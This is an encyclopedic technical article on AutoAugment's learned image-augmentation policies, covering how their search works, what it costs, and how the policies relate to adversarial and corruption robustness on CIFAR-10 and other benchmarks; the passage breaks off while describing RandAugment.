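# AutoAugment: learned image augmentation policies and their use in robustness research

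## Image augmentation and the two kinds of robustness

AutoAugment is a method for choosing data augmentation automatically. Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. For photographs, a program shifts, mirrors or recolours each image at random and keeps its label. The practice is about as old as deep learning for images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to LeNet, an early image-recognition network, whose developers added nine times as many distorted images to their data to check that a larger training set lowers test error. For a long time people chose the changes by hand. AutoAugment, which a Google Brain team published in 2018, chooses them with a search. It was built to raise ordinary accuracy, but robustness researchers have since used the augmentations it found for other purposes.

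Augmentation mostly teaches a network which differences between images don't matter. If a horse facing left and its mirror image both carry the label "horse", the training loss penalises the network for answering differently, and the network gradually stops depending on direction. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, describe this as teaching a model the invariances of its domain. The label must still be correct after the image is changed, and whether it is depends on the task. Horizontal flipping helps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because a mirrored 3 is not a digit and a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

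Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual default augmentation for this dataset, called the base augmentation from here on, consists of padding, random cropping and horizontal flipping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes padding the image by 4 pixels on each side and then cropping a random 32-by-32 window, which shifts the object slightly from one pass to the next. Flipping mirrors the image half the time.

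*Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three other augmentations that are often used for comparison. Cutout sets the pixels in a random region to zero. MixUp blends two whole images and their labels in the same ratio, so a label can be 70% cat and 30% ship. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image occupies.

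### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

"Robustness" covers two quite different properties, and an augmentation can help with one and do nothing for the other.

A classifier is robust to common corruptions if it stays accurate on images damaged in ordinary use. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of existing datasets, including CIFAR-10. The corruptions fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression). Fog and camera shake are not chosen to fool a particular classifier, so the natural measure is average accuracy across all the corruptions. The benchmark's protocol discourages training on the test corruptions, since the aim is to measure how well a network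 copes with damage that is new to it.

Robustness to adversarial perturbations concerns the worst case. An attacker who knows the classifier computes, for one particular image, a change too small for a person to notice that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Even one permitted change that succeeds counts as a failure, however rare such changes may be among all the possible ones. A defence can improve one kind of robustness without securing the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already got around, still made networks substantially steadier under common, non-adversarial perturbations.

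On CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 255, by at most 8 in either direction. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them. Researchers usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the bound 8/255, or about 0.031. The largest absolute change to any single value is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation $\delta$, so the bound is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$.

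### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, which is high when the network assigns high probability to a wrong label. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

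Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point within the bound, PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips back anything that has left the permitted region:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

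where $\Pi$ stands for the clipping. A typical run during training takes ten such steps, and since each step needs its own pass through the network, adversarial training is slow, typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. To see whether PGD misses much, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

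Robustness bought this way costs ordinary accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the exchange explicit in a method called TRADES, whose loss has two terms:

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term penalizes the network $f$ for misclassifying the unperturbed image. The second penalizes differences between its outputs on the original image and the perturbed image $x'$, whether or not those outputs are correct, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from the data. The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

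### Measuring robust accuracy

Those two figures are clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and it is straightforward to measure. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure must be reported with the attack used. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would cause errors, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

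Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose that limit can be when they re-tested about fifty published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They identified two weaknesses in PGD as people normally run it, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. For one CIFAR-10 model, dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD far more effective, so part of the model's apparent robustness had come from the scale of its outputs.

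AutoAttack, which is unrelated to AutoAugment despite its name, tests robustness with four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

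AutoAttack produced lower scores than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and 13 of them fell by more than ten percentage points. Plain adversarial training held up rather well, with Mądry's model going from 47.04% to 44.04% and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. But one defence fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%, which put it below Mądry's model instead of far above it. A PGD figure from one paper therefore cannot be compared with an AutoAttack figure from another. The gap between the two attacks varies from model to model, so no fixed correction will convert one figure into the other, and even a ranking of models based on such a comparison may be wrong.

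Some papers choose their own attacks to measure robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues mostly report accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD and another attack called MultiTargeted. One of their larger CIFAR-100 models scores 33.24% under this mixture and 32.43% under AutoAttack. The difference is small, but some papers in this field report improvements that are no bigger.

### Robust overfitting

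Ordinary image classifiers can usually be trained indefinitely without getting worse on new images, but adversarially trained classifiers lose robustness to attacks on new images if training continues too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then falls to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They named this effect robust overfitting and saw it on every dataset they tried, with TRADES as well as with Mądry's method.

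A simple remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy peaks. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to find that point and reached 53.1% on a smaller network, compared with 53.3% at the checkpoint that scored best on the test set. With early stopping alone, Mądry's original method matched TRADES, which suggests that a good part of the progress reported in between had come from choosing the right moment to stop. Augmentation did not match early stopping. When the same smaller network was trained to the end, it finished at 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp.

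Researchers still debate why the decline happens. The most direct evidence comes from Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each model at its peak. All 60 ResNet-18 models failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a much larger network the number was 1,559, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image, and bad data cannot be the full explanation. Lee and Chung then built training sets in which such images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones, and robust overfitting worsened as the share of these images grew.

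Their mathematical model, a two-layer network, suggests a mechanism. The network first learns the features it is able to learn. The images it has mastered then hardly affect the weights any more, but the unlearnable ones keep pushing, and the network ends up fitting them by memorising incidental noise, which an attacker can exploit on new images. The proof assumes a network that by construction cannot represent what the hard images contain, so the swapping experiment carries more of the weight. If the account is right, augmentation could cut both ways. Varied copies should make noise harder to memorise, but a copy so drastic that the network cannot learn it robustly might join the images that do the damage. (The second half is an inference; Lee and Chung swapped images, not augmentations.)

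Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, give a different explanation. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels do to cars and trucks. A wheel helps the network rule out the other eight classes, but on a car it also raises the score for "truck", which increases the training loss. Wei and colleagues found that networks rely on shared features more and more until robust accuracy peaks, and less afterwards. The effect is stronger at larger perturbation bounds, where robust overfitting is also worse. Most of this evidence compares the same network at different times, so it is stronger evidence that the use of shared features and robust accuracy decline together than that one decline causes the other. The two explanations are compatible, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists others based on the expressive power a robust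 classifier needs or the stability of the training process.

Weight averaging turned out to change the verdict on augmentation. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and after every step nudges it towards the current ones:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.999$, the value Rebuffi and colleagues use, the copy is a running average over roughly the last thousand steps, and this copy is the one evaluated. On a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network common in this literature, averaging raised early-stopped robust accuracy under the base augmentation only from 53.66% to 54.44%. With CutMix, it raised robust accuracy from about 52.5%, slightly below the base augmentation, to 57.50%. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the variety among the averaged networks. Under CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training, but snapshots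 from different moments make different mistakes. On the 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Averaging their weights works much like taking a vote among their predictions. Under the base augmentation, the later snapshots are less robust, so including them lowers the averaged model's accuracy.

The base augmentation is modest, but it matters more than one might expect. With no augmentation, the same network reached 42.27% without averaging and 49.74% with it.

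Batch normalisation, a type of network layer, also matters for augmentation. During training, it rescales the signals inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses running averages of those statistics instead. This relies on the images in a batch being broadly alike. If half of them have inverted colours or stretched contrast, the layer computes one set of statistics for two different populations, and the running averages it later applies to clean test images fit neither population well.

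## How AutoAugment searches for a policy

AutoAugment turns the choice of augmentation into a search over a finite but enormous set of options. Cubuk and colleagues chose a fixed set of image-processing functions, with ten strengths and eleven probabilities to choose from, and used a program to search for the combination that gave the most accurate classifier.

A policy is a set of sub-policies, each made of two operations in a fixed order. An operation is an image-processing function, such as Rotate or Equalize. Each operation in a sub-policy has its own probability, which is the chance that the program applies it to a given image, and its own magnitude, which sets how strong the change is. Each time an image comes up in training, the program picks one sub-policy uniformly at random and runs the image through it. The same image may therefore be rotated in one epoch (one pass through the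 training set) and recoloured in the next.

### Sixteen operations

Fourteen of the operations come from PIL, a Python image library. Cubuk and colleagues considered every PIL function that takes an image and returns one. They added Cutout and SamplePairing, which faintly blends in a second image but keeps the first one's label. Horizontal flipping is not one of the operations, but the base augmentation includes it.

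| Operation | Effect | Range of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| ShearX, ShearY | Slants the image along the horizontal or vertical axis | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| TranslateX, TranslateY | Shifts the image sideways or up and down | −150 to 150 pixels |
| Rotate | Turns the image | −30 to 30 degrees |
| AutoContrast | Stretches contrast until the darkest pixel is black and the lightest white | none |
| Invert | Turns the image into its negative | none |
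| Equalize | Evens out the histogram, so that dark, middle and light values are about equally common | none |
| Solarize | Inverts only the pixels above a threshold | threshold of 0 to 256 |
| Posterize | Keeps fewer bits for each colour value | 4 to 8 bits |
| Contrast | Moves the image towards plain grey or away from it | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Color | Moves the image towards black and white or away from it | 0.1 to 1.9 |
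| Brightness | Darkens or lightens the image | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Sharpness | Blurs or sharpens the image | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Cutout | Greys out a random square | side of 0 to 60 pixels |
| SamplePairing | Blends in another image from the same batch | weight of 0 to 0.4 |

For the four operations whose values range from 0.1 to 1.9, a value of 1 leaves the image unchanged. The pixel distances are for images of 331 by 331 pixels, where the largest shift is 45% of the width, and they are shorter for smaller images.

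The search needs a finite list, so Cubuk and colleagues cut each range into ten evenly spaced magnitudes, numbered 0 to 9, and allowed eleven probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A single operation can then take $16 \times 10 \times 11 = 1{,}760$ settings. A sub-policy holds two operations, which gives $1{,}760^2$, or about 3.1 million possibilities. During the search a policy has five sub-policies and hence ten operations:

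$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

This figure counts many policies more than once, because AutoContrast, Invert and Equalize ignore their magnitude, an operation with probability 0 does nothing regardless of its other settings, and the order of the five sub-policies doesn't matter. Without these repeats, roughly $10^{29}$ policies remain, still far too many to try one by one.

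### One image through one sub-policy

The second of the 25 sub-policies that Cubuk and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 reads (Rotate, 0.7, 2), (TranslateX, 0.3, 9). The first number in each bracket is the probability and the second the magnitude. In the code that Google released for CIFAR-10, TensorFlow's *augmentation_transforms.py* (2018), level 2 of Rotate means 6 degrees and level 9 of TranslateX means 9 pixels, a good quarter of the image's width. The program makes a separate random decision for each operation, so there are four possible outcomes:

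| Rotate | TranslateX | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | the image as it was | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| yes | no | turned by 6 degrees | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| no | yes | shifted by 9 pixels | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| yes | yes | turned by 6 degrees, then shifted by 9 pixels | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |

The code also chooses the direction of each rotation and each shift at random, with equal probability. This gives nine possible images: the original, two that are only rotated, two that are only shifted, and four that are both rotated and shifted. On average, each image is assigned this sub-policy in one epoch out of 25. Cubuk and colleagues trained one of their networks for 1,800 epochs, so each image would be assigned it about 72 times, and both operations would apply in about 15 of those.

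The policy is used in addition to the usual augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the program applies the base augmentation first, then the sub-policy, and finally Cutout with a 16-by-16-pixel square, so a network trained "with AutoAugment" in the original experiments was trained with all three.

PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, still includes all three published policies, but it converts their magnitude levels differently from Google's code. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._auto_augment*, level 2 of Rotate is 6.7 degrees, a negligible difference from Google's value. Level 9 of TranslateX moves a CIFAR-10 image by 14 pixels instead of 9. Posterize at level 7 leaves 32 shades per colour channel in PyTorch and only 4 in Google's code. The largest difference is in Color at level 0, which another CIFAR-10 sub-policy uses with probability 0.7. Google's code removes nearly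 all the colour from the image, while PyTorch's leaves it unchanged. Two research groups can therefore both report using AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy but have trained on visibly different images.

### The search loop

The controller, which proposes policies, is a recurrent neural network that produces its output one item at a time, taking earlier items into account. Cubuk and colleagues took its training procedure from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), an earlier paper on searching for network architectures that three of them had worked on. The controller in that paper is a single-layer LSTM, a standard recurrent design, with 100 hidden units, which makes it much smaller than the networks it helps to improve.

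A policy contains ten operations, each with a type, a probability and a magnitude, so the controller generates it in 30 steps. At each step, the controller assigns a probability to every available option. The program then samples one option from those probabilities and feeds it back into the controller as input for the next step. The controller's initial weights are small random numbers, so the first policies it proposes are nearly random.

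The program then tests the proposed policy by using it to train a child model from scratch. The child model is a Wide-ResNet-40-2, a fairly small classifier with 40 layers and a widening factor of 2. It is trained for 120 epochs on 4,000 randomly selected CIFAR-10 images. The program then measures the child model's accuracy on validation images held out of training. This accuracy is the reward for the 30 choices, and the child model is not used again.

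The reward measures only clean accuracy. The child model trains on images without adversarial perturbations, and the reward doesn't include its accuracy under PGD or on noisy and blurred photographs. The search therefore wouldn't penalize a policy that made classifiers much easier to attack, as long as their clean accuracy didn't fall. Any change in adversarial or corruption robustness, good or bad, is a side effect.

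After the test, the controller's weights have to change so that it proposes better policies. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because no small step leads from Rotate to Equalize. Reinforcement learning adjusts the odds of each choice instead. If $a_1, \dots, a_{30}$ are the choices and $\phi$ the controller's weights, the probability of a whole policy $a$ is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

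$$p_\phi(a) = \prod_{t=1}^{30} p_\phi(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Training aims to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\phi}[R(a)]$, where $R(a)$ is the child model's validation accuracy. The gradient of that quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\phi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a)\big]$$

which needs only the reward and the controller's own probabilities. The update never has to look inside the child model. Choices that keep turning up in high-scoring policies become more likely, and the others become rarer. The search uses a more cautious form of this update, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the probabilities can move at once. In the architecture search, PPO had trained the controller faster and more stably than REINFORCE, the plain version.

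The loop runs until the controller has proposed about 15,000 policies. Cubuk and colleagues then join the five highest-scoring policies into one with $5 \times 5 = 25$ sub-policies, which they publish and use to train the full-sized networks. The joined policy is never tested as a whole during the search.

### Why the child models train for 120 epochs

Using just 4,000 images makes it practical to train each child model for 120 epochs. The model sees 480,000 augmented images in total, fewer than it would in ten epochs on the full dataset. Cubuk and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training time, training for more epochs on fewer images was more informative than training for fewer epochs on more images. A child model with five sub-policies needed more than 80 to 100 epochs to benefit fully from all of them, because each sub-policy has to be applied to the images a certain number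 of times.

A shorter test can misrank policies. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) scored thousands of augmentation programs after a single epoch, retrained the leading ones for 20 epochs and compared the two rankings. The correlation was 0.756 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, but near zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, AutoAugment reached 40.8% accuracy, against 58.3% with no augmentation. After 20 epochs, the gap had shrunk to about one point (75.4% against 76.6%). Strong augmentation slows learning at first, and any benefit comes later. A controller trained on one-epoch scores would probably have learned not to augment the images.

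*Population Based Augmentation* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2019) argues that augmentation mostly affects the last part of training, so a fair estimate of a fixed policy's value requires training a model almost to the end. AutoAugment's search does that, but with a small network and a small dataset, and it relies on the winning policy also being good for a large network trained on 50,000 images. Because augmentation helps most when data are scarce, the search may well favour stronger changes than the full dataset needs.

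Some evidence also supports using 25 sub-policies. Cubuk and colleagues collected 500 good sub-policies, drew random sets of different sizes from them, and trained a WRN-28-10 with each set for 200 epochs. Validation accuracy improved with set size up to about 20 sub-policies. The full-sized networks train for longer than the child models, so they can benefit from the larger set.

Cubuk and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for policies, but they wrote that genetic programming or even random search might improve on their results. Later comparisons with randomly chosen policies made this possibility more interesting.

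### The cost of a search

Cubuk and colleagues put the search time on Tesla P100 GPUs at 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for SVHN and 15,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The CIFAR-10 search tested 15,000 policies, which works out to 20 minutes per child model. A single GPU would have needed about seven months for CIFAR-10 and more than twenty for ImageNet. Ho and colleagues put the cost of the CIFAR-10 search at $7,500, assuming $1.50 per GPU hour.

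They also noted that Google had not released the search code. Google did publish the finished policies and the code to train with them. Robustness researchers have mostly used these published policies instead of searching for their own, largely because a table of 25 sub-policies was free to copy and very few people could afford to run a new search.

Shrestha and colleagues credit AutoAugment with establishing a problem that the field has worked on since, the amount of compute the search requires. Later methods soon reduced it sharply. Ho and colleagues' method needed 5 GPU hours. It trains 16 child models in parallel in a single run. At regular intervals, models in the bottom quarter copy the weights and augmentation settings of models in the top quarter, then vary the settings slightly. This produces a schedule that changes during training, with which a WRN-28-10 reached an error of 2.58%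 on CIFAR-10, against 2.68% with AutoAugment. A year later, *DADA* (2020) reported an error of 2.7% after a search of 0.1 GPU hours, and listed AutoAugment at 2.6%. The studies timed their searches on different GPUs, so the ratios are rough, but the hardware differences are small compared with a factor of a thousand or more. *Learning Tree-Structured Composition of Data Augmentation* (2024), whose search takes 4.7 GPU hours, still uses AutoAugment's 5,000 for comparison, and *Ctrl-A* (2026) still ranks AutoAugment among the most influential methods of its kind.

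As a way of finding policies, then, AutoAugment's search is a museum piece. The policies it found have lasted much better.

### Accuracy and transfer

AutoAugment set records on all the main image benchmarks when it appeared in 2018. The table gives percentage test errors for one network, WRN-28-10. "Reduced" means the network trained only on the images used in the search, 4,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for SVHN.

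| Dataset | Standard augmentation | With Cutout | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.87 | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 18.84 | 16.50 | 14.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.80 | 18.41 | 17.09 |
| SVHN | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| SVHN, reduced | 13.21 | 32.50 | 8.15 |

Except on reduced SVHN, the last column includes Cutout, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, not the first. On full CIFAR-10, Cutout alone lowers error by 0.79 percentage points, and the learned policy lowers it by another 0.40. On reduced CIFAR-10, the policy lowers error by 2.37 points beyond Cutout, which is consistent with augmentation mattering more when there are fewer images. Cutout raised error substantially on reduced SVHN, and Cubuk and colleagues left it out when they trained with AutoAugment there.

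AutoAugment's best CIFAR-10 result was an error of 1.48%, using a larger network called PyramidNet+ShakeDrop. The previous record was 2.13%. The same network had an error of 4.4% on a new set of CIFAR-10 images, which other researchers had collected to see whether a decade of work on one test set had inflated scores. That was 2.9 points worse than on the original test set. An earlier model of the same architecture, trained without AutoAugment, had an error of 7.7% on the new images, 4.6 points worse than on the original set. This is an early hint that the policies help when the images change a little, though new natural photographs are a much gentler test than corrupted or adversarially altered images.

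On ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues reached 83.5% accuracy with a very large network, slightly above the previous best without extra training data, 83.1%. The gain was larger for an ordinary network, ResNet-50, whose error fell from 23.69% with the usual hand-made preprocessing to 22.37% with AutoAugment.

The policies also worked on datasets not used in the search. The CIFAR-100 row in the table uses the policy found on CIFAR-10. Cubuk and colleagues also applied the ImageNet policy to five smaller datasets, training a different kind of network from scratch on each. The error fell on all five, for example from 19.35% to 13.07% on Caltech-101, a mixed set of objects, and from 6.35% to 5.19% on Stanford Cars. The Stanford Cars result beat the previous best of 5.9%, even though that came from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

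Cubuk and colleagues claimed that the policies never hurt performance, even on a dataset other than the one they were learned on. That was true in their own long training runs. In 20-epoch runs by Shrestha and colleagues, AutoAugment did slightly worse than no augmentation on both CIFAR datasets and better on SVHN. They used the library's default settings, which in PyTorch means the ImageNet policy, and trained each model only once, so a difference of about a point is weak evidence. But the result fits the other evidence that these policies need long training.

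### The three published policies

Each published policy has 25 sub-policies and therefore 50 places for an operation. Counting how often each operation fills a place shows how differently the three searches turned out:

| Operation | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalize | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| AutoContrast | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Color | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Sharpness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Brightness | 4 | 0 | 0 |
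| Solarize | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Invert | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Contrast | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Posterize | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| ShearX and ShearY | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| TranslateX and TranslateY | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Rotate | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Cutout and SamplePairing were on the menu but appear in none of the three.

In the CIFAR-10 policy, 40 of the 50 operations change colour, contrast or sharpness, and translation is the only geometric operation it uses often. The ImageNet policy also favours colour, contrast and sharpness changes, with Equalize making up a third of its operations, but it adds Rotate, often at 24 degrees or more. In the SVHN policy, by contrast, shearing and Invert together make up more than half of the operations, and Color, Brightness and Sharpness are absent.

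The policies differ more in how often they apply Invert than in how many times they include it, because the probabilities differ too. In the CIFAR-10 policy, the three uses of Invert have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the policy turns fewer than 1% of images into negatives. The SVHN policy does this to about 30% of images.

According to *Improving Deep Learning Performance with AutoAugment* (Cubuk and Zoph, 2018), each policy reflects how images in the dataset vary without changing the label. People photograph house numbers at an angle, so slanted digits are common in SVHN, and training on them helps a network. House numbers also appear as light digits on dark walls and dark digits on light walls. Only the contrast between the digit and its background matters, and Invert preserves that contrast while swapping light and dark. In photographs of animals and vehicles, colour carries information.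 A frog is usually green or brown, and a negative of a frog looks like nothing in the test set. Modest changes to colour and contrast, however, resemble differences in lighting and cameras.

This explanation is sensible, and one result supports it. When Cubuk and colleagues trained on SVHN with the CIFAR-10 policy, accuracy improved slightly, but less than with SVHN's own policy. However, they arrived at the explanation after seeing the policies, and it doesn't fit them everywhere. Cubuk and Zoph state that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the method uses no shearing and does not invert colours completely, because the images would look unrealistic, but the published tables contain both operations. Three of the ImageNet sub-policies apply Invert with probability 0.6, which turns about 7% of the training images into negatives, and two of the three always apply Equalize afterwards. The resulting images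 look unrealistic, but the search kept these sub-policies because it scored policies only by the accuracy of the child models.

The tables are also less varied than 25 sub-policies would suggest. Five sub-policies in the ImageNet policy are exact copies of others, leaving 20 distinct ones. In the SVHN policy, two pairs differ only in the magnitude of Invert or Equalize, which neither operation uses. The tables probably list the five winning policies one after another. If so, the first three SVHN winners all start with the same ShearX setting and have Invert at probability 0.9 in their fourth sub-policy. The controller had apparently settled on one pattern and was making small changes to it by the time it produced its best proposals.

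## What the search adds over random choice

AutoAugment's gain could have come from the controller learning which operations, probabilities and magnitudes suit a dataset, or from the available operations being so good that almost any varied mixture of them helps. Cubuk and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by randomising their own policy and training a WRN-28-10 with the result. They first kept the published operations but gave each one a random probability and magnitude, then randomised the operations as well. They trained with 20 random versions in each case.

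| Augmentation | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Base augmentation | 3.9 |
| Base augmentation and Cutout | 3.1 |
| Wholly random policies | 3.1 |
| Learned operations, random probabilities and magnitudes | 3.0 |
| Learned policy | 2.6 |

(The 2.6% is presumably the 2.68% given earlier, rounded down, so the real gaps may be slightly smaller.)

The random policies showed no improvement over Cutout alone, which reaches 3.1% error. Cubuk and colleagues counted the random policies as a clear improvement over the base augmentation, but the runs with those policies also included Cutout.

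The learned policy did improve on random choice. The random policies' errors had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, and even the best of the 20, with an error of 3.0%, did worse than the learned policy. Most of the advantage seems to come from the probabilities and magnitudes, since randomising those alone removed 0.4 of the 0.5 points. The choice of operations may still matter, because a low probability can effectively drop an operation. For example, the learned policy's three uses of Invert turn fewer than 1% of images into negatives, but would turn about 6% into negatives with random probabilities, which average 0.5.

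Variety among sub-policies also matters. In Cubuk and colleagues' test with sets drawn from a pool of good sub-policies, accuracy stopped improving at about 20 sub-policies. *Fast AutoAugment* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with 400 sub-policies from its own search and found gains up to 100 or 125. Both pools contained only sub-policies that a search had already selected, so the tests show that variety helps among good sub-policies but not whether it can replace selection.

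### Cheaper searches

Population Based Augmentation, the schedule-learning method of Ho and colleagues, uses two copies of each of 15 operations. Each copy has its own probability and magnitude, for a total of 60 settings, all of which start at zero. The method applies at most two operations to an image. In the CIFAR-10 schedule, the magnitudes rose quickly and levelled off around epoch 130 of 200, so the network trained on mild changes first and strong ones later.

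Ho and colleagues tested whether the order of the policies matters by training a WRN-28-10 with altered schedules. The original schedule gave an error of 2.58%. Shuffling its policies gave 2.66%, using the final policy throughout gave 2.76%, and randomly picking one of the policies for each batch gave 2.89%. They trained with each altered schedule only once, and the original's error varied by about 0.06 points between runs, so the 0.08-point gap from shuffling could be due to chance. If the shuffled schedule is almost as good, moving from easy to hard policies cannot explain much of the method's success.

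They also measured how well random choice performs. They trained 250 child models with random policies and 250 with random schedules, then estimated the best accuracy expected from a given number of tries. Even 250 tries were not quite enough to match one run of their search, which trains 16 models. A directed search therefore uses much less computing than a random one, regardless of how much it improves the final accuracy.

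The two searches also produced different choices of operations for CIFAR-10. Ho and colleagues' schedule relies heavily on Invert, Posterize and Cutout, while AutoAugment's policy hardly uses any of the three. Yet both searches used the same amount of data and the same type of child model, and they led to almost the same accuracy. Neither set of choices can be essential, so it is risky to read a policy as a description of its dataset.

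Fast AutoAugment removes the most expensive step, training a new child model for every policy. Lim and colleagues split the training images into two parts, $D_M$ and $D_A$, and train a network on $D_M$ without any of the candidate policies. They then apply each candidate policy $\mathcal{T}$ to $D_A$ and look for the one that the trained network, with weights $\theta^*$, handles best:

$$\mathcal{T}_* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{T}} R(\theta^* \mid \mathcal{T}(D_A))$$

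Here $R$ is accuracy. A standard optimiser proposes new candidates based on earlier scores, and the search runs on five different splits and pools the best policies. AutoAugment scores a policy by how much training on its images improves accuracy on clean ones. This method instead scores a policy by how accurately a network trained on ordinary images classifies the augmented ones. A policy that changed nothing would score fairly well, so the score mainly filters out policies that damage the images, and much of the variety comes from pooling. The CIFAR-10 search took 3.5 GPU hours and gave an error of 2.7% on a WRN-28-10, against 2.6% for AutoAugment.

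### Two settings, then none

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) does not learn separate settings for each operation. Its 14 operations are those of AutoAugment except Invert, Cutout and SamplePairing, plus one that leaves the image unchanged. For each image, RandAugment draws $N$ operations with equal probability and applies them all at the same magnitude $M$. Only $N$ and $M$ need tuning, and for CIFAR-10 the team tried one value of $N$ and five of $M$.

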